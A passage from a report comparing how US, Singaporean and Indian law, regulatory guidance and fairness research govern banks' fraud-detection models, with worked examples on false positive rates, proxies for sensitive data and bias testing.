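If the vendor is a consumer reporting agency, the applicant can get the report, see the nine accounts and explain that the phone used to belong to someone else. The agency may reply that its record of the phone is accurate, and the applicant's best answer is that the record is still wrong about them.

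If the vendor is not an agency, federal law does not require the bank to give the applicant an explanation. The Act gives people some rights over information from other sources, but only when a lender refuses them credit or charges more for it. Someone refused a credit card could ask what kind of information the bank had used, and also demand reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The applicant for the checking account may never learn that the phone was the problem, and could use the same phone to apply at another bank.

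### Data that arrive through open banking

With a customer's permission, a bank or financial technology company can also get that person's payment history from another bank, which is known as open banking. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic copies of their financial data. In October 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule on how companies may collect and use these data on consumers' behalf.

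The rule is much closer to European law than Gramm-Leach-Bliley is. Under CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, a company may collect, use and keep only what is reasonably necessary for the product the consumer requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of the data do not qualify as part of another product. The company may also use the data to prevent fraud, again including "potential" fraud, and to improve the requested product. A budgeting app could therefore probably train a model to protect its own users. It could also share data with a fraud-detection company that accepted the same limits, but it could not sell the data.

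The consumer's permission lasts at most a year. If the consumer withdraws it or does not renew it, the company must stop collecting data. It must also stop using and keeping the data it already has, unless doing so is still reasonably necessary to provide the requested product. A fraudster could therefore withdraw permission in order to get evidence deleted. To keep records of a suspected fraud, the company would have to argue that they are still necessary to run the service safely. That is plausible for one suspicious account but much less so for the histories of all former users.

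The right of access does not cover a bank's fraud files. *Open Banking* (2023), a summary of the proposed rule by the law firm Orrick, lists data collected solely to combat fraud among the data a bank could withhold. The statute itself exempts information collected to prevent fraud and the algorithms behind risk scores.

On 29 October 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky blocked the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the bureau finishes reconsidering it, according to Law360's *Forcht Bank, NA et al v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau et al*. The judge held that the banks challenging the rule were likely to win. PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite* explains that he read section 1033 as giving access to consumers and to agents with duties similar to a trustee's, which would exclude ordinary commercial companies. He also faulted the CFPB for not weighing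 the combined security risks of opening up so much data.

The CFPB had already reopened the rule for comment in August 2025, asking about fees, security and privacy (Mondaq's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*, 2025). The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed while the court order was in force (Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026). By August 2026 the CFPB had sent a revised proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026) but had not made its contents public.

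For fraud detection, the limits on secondary use matter more than whether banks may charge for access, although most of the public argument is about charging. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that a revised rule could loosen those limits. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, asked the CFPB to keep strong privacy and security protections. In Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Welcomes CFPB’s Decision to Revise Biden-Era Section 1033 Rule*, banks argue that compulsory sharing created a risk of fraud. Both concerns are reasonable, because every additional company that holds payment histories is another target for thieves.

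A company should not ignore the rule in the meantime, because the court order binds only the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that state authorities might still try to enforce the rule.

### State exemptions and California's rules

About twenty states have general privacy acts that give consumers rights such as accessing and deleting their data. Most of these acts exempt financial institutions covered by Gramm-Leach-Bliley, so a bank's customers usually cannot use these rights against it. Connecticut and Montana recently narrowed their exemptions, but banks generally remain exempt there.

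California's Consumer Privacy Act exempts information that Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers, rather than the institutions that hold it. That information includes most of what a bank knows about its customers and applicants, but the act can apply to other data the bank holds. In the device example, the training data may describe phones whose owners never dealt with the bank. If the vendor collected this data from apps rather than financial firms, those phone owners may have rights under California law that the rejected applicant lacks. However, a company can refuse to delete data that it reasonably needs to protect against fraud.

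California also regulates the "sale" of data, which includes exchanges for something other than money. The Electronic Transactions Association (2019), a payments trade group, said that disclosing data to prevent fraud is arguably not a sale, because the company gets nothing of value in return. This argument is weaker if a vendor gives better scores or lower prices to companies that contribute data.

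The state's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and companies already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as whether to offer someone a loan or deposit account. Companies must give notice beforehand, explain a decision on request, and let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Companies can withhold details that would help fraudsters. But the rules are part of the Consumer Privacy Act, so the exemption for bank data applies to them too, and they probably wouldn't help the rejected applicant.

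### Colorado's exclusion for anti-fraud technology

Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the new law drops compulsory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new law's remaining consumer rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

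These rights apply when automated technology materially influences a decision about, for example, a job, insurance or a financial service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a person who is refused must receive a notice within 30 days describing the decision and the technology's role in it. They can also correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome and may not simply defer to the software.

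Colorado's new AI law gives banks no general exemption. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* notes that the law exempts neither institutions nor data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) adds that it applies to data sets that California's rules exclude.

The text published by the Colorado General Assembly excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, including identity verification and monitoring and reporting controls "required under state or federal law". The more natural reading is that the quoted phrase describes only some of these examples and doesn't limit the whole exclusion, which would therefore also cover fraud models that go beyond a bank's legal duties.

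Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) reads the exclusion as covering fraud systems only to the extent that they are used to prevent fraud. If a bank also used its fraud score to set a customer's overdraft limit, that second use would fall under the law. The EU's AI Act raises a similar problem when a bank uses a fraud score in a loan decision. If the bank that declined the checking account used the score only to prevent fraud, the applicant has no right to a notice or human review under Colorado's law.

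The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, provided the Colorado attorney general completes the rules in time. The attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI challenged the original law in federal court. Proskauer reports that an April 2026 order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on a motion by xAI. That motion is due within 28 days of the final rules.

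### Model risk management after SR 11-7

American banks must also control their models for financial safety. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on developing, validating and governing models, which banks treated as close to binding. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. SR 26-2 also replaces a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models among the other withdrawn documents.

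SR 26-2 is less demanding in several ways. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers statistical and machine-learning models but excludes fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including the excluded kinds. A model trained on whole payment histories, like Revolut's, is built much like a language model, but it is probably still covered if it only produces a fraud score.

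The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Wrongly declining an account costs the bank very little, so a bank could follow the guidance well and still rarely consider the applicant with the second-hand phone.

### What validation of a fraud model involves

Validation checks whether a model works as intended, and is done by people with enough expertise and independence to challenge its developers. Under SR 26-2, it normally happens before the model is first used. A bank facing a new type of fraud could deploy a model before validating it, but should consider extra controls, such as limiting what the model may block.

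Validators first examine the design. In the device example, they should ask whether the number of accounts opened from a device means the same thing when the device is a second-hand phone or a library computer. They have to ask these questions about purchased models too, even if the vendor keeps its code and training data secret.

Next they compare the model's output with what happened. This is difficult because they never learn whether a declined applicant would have committed fraud, the same gap that Zeimarani and colleagues identified for blocked payments. Carefully investigating a random sample can partly fill this gap. In the base case of the earlier worked example, the model produced about 5,400 alerts, of which 7.4% were frauds. If analysts thoroughly investigated 540 of these, chosen at random, they should find about 40 frauds. Finding only 20 would suggest that the model had become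 much less precise.

A bank has to keep monitoring its fraud detection model after deployment. Uddin trained several models on a public set of 590,540 transactions and tested them on later ones, using AUC as the measure. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. For one type of neural network, it fell from 0.9205 to 0.8579, which means the model ranked about 14% of such pairs in the wrong order, up from 8%. For a model based on decision trees, AUC fell by only 0.0017. These results come from one dataset, but they show why a bank should not choose a model only by its performance when it was built.

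Uddin also removed groups of features to see which ones mattered. Leaving out links between accounts reduced AUC by 0.0294, more than any other removal. This test helps justify the model's design, but SR 26-2, unlike European law, does not require a bank to drop data that add little to the model's performance.

The paper's fairness test is less convincing. Uddin estimated customers' demographic groups and found no significant differences between the groups in which features influenced their scores. The public dataset contains no surnames, which makes such estimates doubtful. More importantly, a model can rely on the same features for two groups and still wrongly flag customers in one group twice as often. A bank should compare the groups' false positive rates directly.

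### The argument over broad exceptions

Broad exceptions let banks detect fraud that their own records would not reveal, and they prevent criminals from opting out of data sharing. Banks can also use a new sign of fraud as soon as they find it, while Arnal fears that European banks may have to wait for legislators to add it to the list of data they may share. Small banks may benefit most, because they see few frauds and can buy information from others about devices and accounts.

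The case against these exceptions is that a customer's rights depend on facts the customer can't see, such as whether a vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency. Errors can then persist because nobody outside the bank knows about them. The need for secrecy justifies withholding thresholds and detection methods, but it is a poor reason to deny someone a human review, which need not reveal either. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley exception for sharing data is therefore easier to defend than Colorado's exclusion, which removes both the review and the explanation.

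Congress is considering the GUARD Financial Data Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's survey of open banking, the bill would set a federal data minimisation rule, limiting financial institutions to data that are "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each stated purpose, and would require more notice about their use of AI. It would also override state privacy laws for institutions covered by Gramm-Leach-Bliley, so states could no longer give customers stronger rights over bank data.

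Lawsuits may lead banks to block more payments. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, Gilfix and Gicqueau argue that documented alerts could become evidence of what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment from an elderly customer's account. A bank that ignores a correct alert may have to explain why in court. The applicant with the second-hand phone has no comparable evidence, because the bank may never have to disclose why it refused the account.

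## Singapore: ethical AI principles and the measurement of fairness

Since 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has asked banks to consider whether their false positives affect one group of customers more than others. An American bank can follow federal guidance on models without checking this. MAS began with voluntary principles and in October 2026 issued supervisory guidelines that cover many of the same topics.

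Singapore's data-protection law gives banks considerable room to use customer data for fraud detection. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 normally requires consent, but an organisation can use personal data without it if its legitimate interests outweigh any harm to the person. Preventing fraud is a standard example of such an interest. The organisation must assess the likely harm first and tell people that it relies on this exception. The Act has no special category of data and no general right to contest automated decisions, so a wrongly flagged customer depends more on the regulator's expectations of banks than a European customer would.

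### The FEAT principles

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the financial industry together wrote 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). The announcement, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (Mondo Visione, 2018), presents them as guidance for strengthening firms' internal control of data. Macmillan reprints the principles in an annex.

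| Heading | What the principles ask | What this means for a fraud-detection model |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Avoid systematically disadvantaging people or groups without justification, justify the use of personal attributes, and review data and models regularly | Compare false positives between groups, and explain why age or nationality is a feature |
| Ethics | Hold automated decisions to at least the same standards as human ones | Do not let software block a payment for a reason an analyst could not use |
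| Accountability | Have someone approve the model, keep the board informed, answer for purchased models and let people appeal | Give a blocked customer a way to contest the decision, and consider the evidence they supply |
| Transparency | Disclose the use of AI and, on request, explain which data affected a decision and how | Explain a block without publishing the thresholds |

Under the fairness principles, a bank may use age or nationality, or flag one group more often than another, but it should be able to justify doing so. The principles do not define which groups they cover, how to measure a disadvantage or what justifies one. Suppose a model flags older customers more often because criminals target them. That might justify showing them an extra warning before a payment, but it would be a poor reason to freeze their accounts for a week.

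Gradient Institute, one of the organisations that later worked on the assessment method, calls the principles "aspirational" on its project page *Monetary Authority of Singapore*. Banks faced no penalty for ignoring the principles and had no agreed way to check whether they were following them.

### The Veritas method

MAS started the Veritas project with an industry consortium in November 2019 to fill that gap. By February 2022 the consortium had 27 members and had published five white papers, a checklist and open-source software, according to the MAS announcement on the financial news site Mondo Visione.

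The fairness assessment has five parts. A bank applying it to a fraud-detection model would:

1. describe what the system is for, whom it could harm and which groups are at risk;
2. examine the data and the model for unintended bias;
3. measure the disadvantage to each group;
4. justify each personal attribute the model uses;
5. check that monitoring after launch would reveal new problems.

The order matters because the choice of measure in part three depends on the harm identified in part one. In fraud detection, a wrongly blocked payment harms an honest customer, so the false positive rate is the natural measure. In marketing, the harm may be never receiving an offer, so a bank would need a different measure.

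For part four, the software can retrain a model without one attribute and show how accuracy and fairness change. If removing nationality halves the gap between groups and the model still detects almost as much fraud, the bank will struggle to justify keeping it. This is close to the necessity test under European law, but it considers fairness as well as the catch rate.

Veritas included a case on fraud detection in insurance claims. As in bank fraud detection, an honest customer waits while someone investigates, but an insurer can take days to decide. The case is therefore a better guide to measuring bias than to designing a human review.

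### From principles to supervision

In mid-2024 MAS examined how selected banks controlled their models. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), found that banks commonly used models based on decision trees to detect fraud and suspicious transactions. Most of the banks had adopted statements on fair and ethical use. Only some had linked each statement to a specific control and to a department responsible for it.

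According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the banks assessed fairness by listing protected features and checking whether a model had used any of them in training. Where necessary, they also measured whether the model's decisions disadvantaged groups at risk, and they justified the use of the features. Because these later steps are taken only "where necessary", a bank that finds no protected feature in its training data may decide that it has nothing to measure, although its model can still disadvantage a group.

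MAS proposed formal guidelines on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. On 20 March it published a toolkit with a practical handbook, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) reports. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped write it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026.

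The MAS guidelines on AI risk management apply in two stages, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Financial institutions should meet the expectations in sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert describes the first stage as covering oversight and risk-management systems, and the second as covering controls over the life of a model. The draft placed fairness among these life-cycle controls. If the final text keeps it there, banks have until October 2028, almost ten years after the FEAT principles were published, to meet a supervisory expectation on fairness.

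MAS guidelines are not law, and a bank that departs from them commits no offence. But MAS considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. This gives the bank's management a much stronger reason to comply than a voluntary code would.

### What the guidelines ask of a fraud-detection model

Under the draft, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes it, a bank first enters the model in an inventory. In the 2024 review, MAS described such inventories as a way to keep each model within its approved purpose, country and other conditions. A fraud-detection model that a product team used for lending would be outside its approved purpose. The effect resembles purpose limitation, although the aim is to control the bank's risk.

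The bank then rates how much the model matters, both before and after taking safeguards into account. It considers at least the model's impact, its complexity and how far the bank relies on it. A model that blocks the €900 payment without an analyst's involvement would score high on reliance, and its impact would depend on how quickly the customer could clear the alert.

The rating determines how strict the remaining controls should be. The bank must define what it considers a fair outcome and look for harmful bias throughout the model's life. It needs representative data, suitable human oversight, an independent review before launch and monitoring afterwards. The more a decision depends on the model and affects customers, the better the bank must be able to explain it. Fintech News Singapore also reports that banks are expected to test how the model performs within subgroups of customers,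 because an average over all customers can hide differences between them.

ASIFMA, a trade association for banks and other firms in Asian financial markets, objected to the draft's scope. It argued that full controls would be disproportionate for "low-impact internal tools" such as anomaly detection (ASIFMA, 2026). That may be right for software that spots faults in a computer network. Fraud detection also looks for anomalies and runs inside the bank, but its results can block a customer's wage payment. Such a model belongs under strict controls by ASIFMA's own preferred standard, the effect on clients.

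Its objection to complexity as a measure of risk is more convincing, because a simple model can wrongly flag one group just as often as a complicated one. The draft's definition of AI excluded tools that follow only predefined rules, so a fixed rule that holds every transfer to one country would not be subject to the fairness controls. A bank that wants to know how it treats its customers should also test its fixed rules.

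MAS kept the broad scope in its final guidelines. They cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, including AI from other companies, but let firms adapt their controls to their risks (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The government also wants banks to use more AI against crime. On 18 November, Gan Kim Yong announced three national AI missions for financial services, one of them on preventing financial crime (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

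### Sharing suspicions through COSMIC

Banking secrecy in Singapore normally prevents a bank from telling a competitor about a customer. The Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 created an exception for COSMIC, a platform that MAS runs for sharing information on suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. The platform started on 1 April 2024 with six banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered.

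The first phase focused on business customers and three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and payments that help spread weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share information only if a customer shows several warning signs and crosses a set threshold. MAS does not publish the thresholds, because criminals could then stay just below them.

Suppose a new trading company at bank A has no visible staff, receives large sums from unrelated firms and immediately sends them to a company at bank B. Bank A can ask bank B about the recipient. If the signs are more serious, it can send a warning without being asked. If they are more serious still, and bank A has reported its suspicion to the authorities and is ending the relationship, it can place the company on a watchlist for all participants.

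The Act protects a bank from civil claims if it shares information in good faith and with reasonable care. The receiving bank must make its own assessment before closing an account, as it would under the EU's planned payment rules.

COSMIC is much narrower than the Dutch joint monitoring company. Like Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering law, it does not help banks find networks that nobody suspects yet. It also does little directly for the victim of a €900 scam, because the usual mule account belongs to a private individual. A mistaken alert can seriously harm the company it names. If one bank tends to suspect firms whose owners come from a particular country, the watchlist spreads that tendency to the other banks.

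### Comparing false positives between groups

A group's false positive rate is the share of its legitimate customers whom the model wrongly flags. The ratio between two groups is one group's rate divided by the other's. A ratio of 1 means that legitimate customers in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

The following invented groups are small enough to check by hand.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
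|---|---|---|
| Legitimate customers | 800 | 200 |
| Legitimate customers flagged | 8 | 6 |
| **False positive rate** | **1%** | **3%** |
| Fraudsters | 20 | 10 |
| Fraudsters caught | 16 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| Alerts that are true frauds | 67% | 57% |

The ratio is 3% ÷ 1% = 3. An honest older customer is three times as likely to be flagged as an honest younger one, even though the bank wrongly flags more younger customers in total. A bank that compared only the catch rates would find no difference. These numbers are too small to prove anything, since two fewer mistakes among the older customers would lower the ratio to 2.

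Suppose that in the earlier example of a million payments, one group makes 10% of the payments and the same ratio applies, so its false positive rate is three times that of other customers. If the overall rate is 0.5%, the group's rate is 1.25% and the rate for other customers is about 0.42%. The group then receives about 1,250 of the 5,000 false positives, or a quarter. If errors are independent, a group member who makes 20 payments in a month has about a 22% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 8% for other customers. In practice, errors often recur for the same people because the model evaluates the same habits every month.

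Equal false positive rates are not the only reasonable standard. A bank might instead want its alerts to be equally reliable for both groups, so that an analyst can give them the same weight. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why a bank usually can't have both. For any group,

false positive rate = (frauds ÷ legitimate customers) × (false alerts ÷ true alerts) × catch rate.

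For the older group this gives 10/200 × 6/8 × 0.8 = 3%. If the bank improved the model until 67% of alerts were true frauds in this group too, the middle term would fall to one half and the false positive rate to 2%. That is still twice the rate for younger customers, because the ratio of fraud to legitimate customers is twice as high in the older group. As long as fraud rates differ between the groups and the model makes mistakes, at least one of the three measures must differ.

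For blocked payments, the false positive rate should normally come first, because it measures an honest customer's risk of being blocked. When an analyst makes the decision, it matters more that alerts are equally reliable, because a weak alert that looks as strong as the others will mislead the analyst. The bank should choose its measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one on which it does best.

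### Experiments with bank account fraud

Researchers long had little public data for studying these gaps. In 2022, a team that included researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai released the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six sets of one million artificial bank account applications each. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained a generative model on real applications and added noise to protect the applicants. About 1.1% of the applications in the base set are fraudulent.

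The base set imitates the original data. In the other five, the researchers introduced a known problem, with applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over as the main groups:

| Dataset | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|
| Variant I | Their sizes, more than in the base set |
| Variant II | Their fraud rates, more than in the base set |
| Variant III | How easily a model can tell fraud from honest applications |
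| Variant IV | Their fraud rates, but mainly in the training period |
| Variant V | How easily a model can detect fraud, but mainly in the training period |

The researchers trained many models on the earlier months and tested them on later ones. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate applicants overall, then compared that rate across age groups. On the base set, the models wrongly flagged older applicants more often. The gap differed between variants even with the same learning method. A method that looks fair on one bank's data may therefore not be fair on another's.

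Variants IV and V are especially relevant to banks because a model can learn that fraud is common in one age group and keep acting on that pattern after criminals have moved to another. A single fairness test before launch would not detect this. The data also include income and employment status, so a bank could make the same comparison across those groups.

The datasets cover only account opening, not payments, and a 5% false positive rate is ten times the one in the worked example. At 5%, a bank would wrongly flag about 49,000 applicants per million to catch at most 11,000 frauds.

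Later experiments tried to close such gaps. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2023) penalises decision-tree models during training when their error rates differ between groups. The method caused little or no loss of accuracy in tests on public data and on a real case of account-opening fraud. The bank needs to know each person's group during training, but not when it scores a new applicant.

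In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) recommend a simpler method, which is to train the best available model and then adjust the threshold for each group. They compared thousands of models and found that none of the newer methods they could test beat it. Their data came mainly from American surveys, not from banks. In fraud detection, this method would require the bank to know a customer's age or ethnicity at the time of payment and to treat two identical payments differently because of it. That may be defensible for age, but for ethnicity it would be unlawful in many countries, even if the purpose were to reduce discrimination.

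### Why deleting a sensitive field is not enough

The obvious remedy is to remove the sensitive field before training. It fails when other fields carry the same information, which makes them proxies.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 honest customers, of whom 100 were born in a country that its model associates with fraud. Eighty of those 100 send money there every month, as do 20 of the other 900. The bank deletes country of birth from the data, but the model learns to flag regular transfers to that country instead. It flags 80% of the customers born there and about 2% of the rest, so those born there are 36 times as likely to be flagged.

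Deleting the transfers as well would weaken detection, because a payment's destination can be a sign of fraud. Other proxies would remain, such as the phone's language, the customer's neighbourhood, where the customer buys food and the age of the account. A model trained on whole payment histories can combine dozens of them.

A bank can check how much of a deleted field's information remains by training a second model to predict that field from the other features. If the predictions are nearly as accurate as the field itself, deleting it has achieved little. This check finds proxies, but the bank still has to compare the false positive rates to learn whether the fraud-detection model uses them unfairly.

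### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

Data minimisation therefore conflicts with bias testing. A bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity cannot leak or misuse that information, but it also cannot calculate a false positive rate by ethnicity. Testing by age is easier because every bank has its customers' ages. The AI Act's new Article 4a allows European banks to use special-category data for bias testing in limited circumstances. Singapore's identity card shows the holder's race, and the law has no special ban on processing it, so a bank there may find it easier both to test for bias and to misuse the data.

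Some banks estimate ethnicity from names and addresses instead. This avoids asking customers, but errors in the estimates make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the actual false positive rates are 3% for one group and 1% for the other, and one in five people in each estimated group belongs to the other group. The measured rates are then 2.6% and 1.4%, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9. The estimate also creates new sensitive information about a customer who never provided it.

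The bank can avoid much of the conflict by asking only some customers for their ethnicity. With 5,000 legitimate payments from each group and the rates of 1.25% and 0.42% used above, it would expect about 63 false positives in one group and 21 in the other, a difference far too large to be chance. Volunteers could supply these data if there were enough of them, since one person's payments resemble each other. A separate team should hold the answers, keep them out of the fraud-detection model and delete them after the test. However, people who distrust their bank, perhaps because it has already blocked them, are the least likely to volunteer.

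### Complaints about Dutch banks' customer checks

In the Netherlands, the lack of such data has made discrimination hard to establish. Muslim customers, people with foreign-sounding names and religious organisations complained that banks questioned them about ordinary payments or delayed their transfers. These complaints concerned anti-money-laundering checks, but fraud detection involves many similar signals and questions from staff.

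The finance ministry and De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank that supervises these checks, investigated the complaints, and the minister reported to parliament in 2024. The inquiries relied largely on customers' experiences and on how banks organised their checks. They supported the concern that some customers encounter discrimination, and found that banks needed to do more to recognise and prevent it.

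Customer complaints can show that a problem exists, but not how large it is. Customers know what their bank asked them, but not what it asked others who made similar payments. People who feel unfairly treated are more likely to report it, which may exaggerate the problem, but someone whose payment arrives a day late may never suspect that their name played a part. Calculating a false positive rate also requires a count of the honest customers in each group, which complaints don't provide.

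The complaints reveal differences in how customers are treated after a flag, which a test of the model alone would miss. For example, a model might flag two customers for the same cash deposit, and an analyst might accept one customer's explanation by phone but ask the other for three months of receipts. The false positive rates would be equal even though the analyst treated the customers differently. A bank should therefore also compare how many questions each group receives, how long the checks last and how often they end in a closed account.

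Another Dutch case, from outside banking, shows one way to measure the effect. The government's student grants agency used a risk profile to select students it suspected of falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home, but not their origin. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, had the national statistics office compare the selections with the office's records of students' migration background. Its *Preventing Prejudice* (2024) reports that the profile selected students with a non-European background disproportionately often. The agency received only totals for each group, so it never learned any individual student's origin. Banks could ask for a similar comparison if the law let the statistics office accept their data.

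## India: a new law that relies on consent and listed exceptions

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets organisations process personal data if the person has consented or if the use is on a short list of "certain legitimate uses". The Act has no general ground like legitimate interest, which European banks can rely on to train fraud-detection models. An Indian bank must therefore obtain consent or show that its use is on the list or covered by an exemption for fighting crime. The government added detailed rules in November 2025, and most of the Act and the rules will apply from May 2027.

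### How far consent reaches

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and given by a clear action. Consent covers only the data necessary for the purpose stated in the notice. In one of the Act's illustrations, the user of a telemedicine app agrees to share her phone's contact list, but her consent does not cover the list because the app does not need it. A banking app that collected contacts because they might one day help to detect fraud would have the same problem.

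A bank could ask each customer for consent to use their payment, device and behavioural data to detect fraud and train its model. If customers consented before the Act starts, the bank must send them a notice and can keep using their data until they withdraw consent. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. The customer bears the consequences of withdrawing, so a bank might stop offering a service that it cannot run safely without the data. But because consent must be unconditional, refusing an account to everyone who declines to have their data used for training would be risky.

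As in Europe, consent does not work for payment recipients at other banks or for the holders of mule accounts.

The Act may also restrict fraud detection on children's accounts. It treats everyone under 18 as a child and bans "tracking or behavioural monitoring of children". Indian banks can let children of ten and over run their own savings accounts. A model that learns a 15-year-old's spending habits to detect fraud is arguably monitoring behaviour, even though it protects the child.

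### The uses listed in section 7

Several of the legitimate uses in section 7 look promising for a fraud team. Each covers part of its work.

| Listed use | What it could cover | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Data that a person voluntarily provides for a specified purpose, without objecting to the use | Checking the payment the customer has just ordered | Data the app reads from the phone by itself, data on the recipient, and probably training |
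| Functions of the State under a law | Possibly some work of state-owned banks | Private banks |
| Disclosures to the State that a law requires | Reporting a suspicion to the financial intelligence unit | Anything beyond the disclosure |
| Compliance with a judgment or order | Handing over records or freezing an account when a court orders it | The case in question |
| Employment, including protecting the employer from loss | Detecting fraud by the bank's own staff | Customers |

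The law's list of exceptions has no general entry for complying with a legal duty. A European bank that must monitor payments by law can rely on that duty as its legal basis for using customer data, but an Indian bank needs another basis, even when its regulator expects the monitoring.

A 2022 draft of the law would have let organisations process data without express consent for the "prevention and detection of fraud", and separately for credit scoring and network security. The 2023 Act contains none of these exceptions.

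### The exemption for preventing offences

Section 17 exempts personal data processed "in the interest of prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of any offence". A bank can rely on this exemption at least sometimes, because fraud is an offence and the exemption is not limited to the police or other public bodies.

The exemption removes most of the Act. Two duties survive: the bank remains responsible for complying with the law, including when a vendor processes data for it, and it must take reasonable security measures to prevent a data breach. The duties and rights that fall away include:

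- the need for consent or a listed use, and the notice to the customer;
- the duty to make sure that data are complete and accurate before using them for a decision about someone or passing them to another organisation;
- the duty to tell customers and the regulator about a breach;
- the duty to erase data;
- the ban on monitoring children;
- the customer's rights to see, correct and erase data and to have a complaint answered;
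- the government's power to restrict transfers abroad.

Losing the accuracy duty matters most for wrongly flagged customers. Banks do not need inaccurate data to catch criminals, so it is hard to see how dropping this duty helps prevent crime. A narrower exemption could have let banks withhold information from suspects while requiring them to correct mistakes.

The security duty still applies, and breaking it carries a fine of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion). By comparison, Mohan (2026) reports in *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* that all the central bank's penalties in the 2025 financial year totalled ₹53.78 crore across 353 cases.

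### One suspect or every customer

If an analyst examines an account that received six payments from strangers and passed each one on within minutes, the bank is plainly processing data to detect an offence, so the exemption applies.

Training a model on every customer's payments is a harder case because nearly all the data would concern people who had done nothing wrong. In the base case of the earlier worked example, 99.95% of the payments were legitimate. The wording of the exemption still favours the bank. It mentions prevention, which has to start before there is a suspect. Unlike the neighbouring exemptions for legal claims and for regulators, it also does not require the processing to be "necessary".

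The drafting history weakens a bank's argument that this exemption covers routine fraud detection. The 2022 draft contained both the exemption and the separate ground for fraud prevention, which would have been nearly pointless if the exemption already covered that work. A bank can answer that legislators dropped the separate ground for that reason, and nothing in the Act settles which explanation is right.

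The exemption depends on the purpose of the processing, so even a broad reading would not strip customers of all rights over their payment history. When the bank uses the same payment record to produce a statement or advertise a loan, the Act applies in full. But every payment passes through the model, so a broad reading would remove most protections from everyone's data for that purpose. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and a rule with that effect needs a strong justification. A court might therefore read the exemption narrowly.

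The exemption plausibly covers scoring payments for fraud and training a model used only for that purpose. A bank with a multi-purpose model like Revolut's could not rely on the exemption for credit scoring or product recommendations. Since no court has ruled on this, a careful bank would describe fraud detection and model training in its notices, ask for consent where it can, and rely on the exemption only for payment recipients, suspects and customers who withdraw consent. It should also correct errors whether or not the Act requires it.

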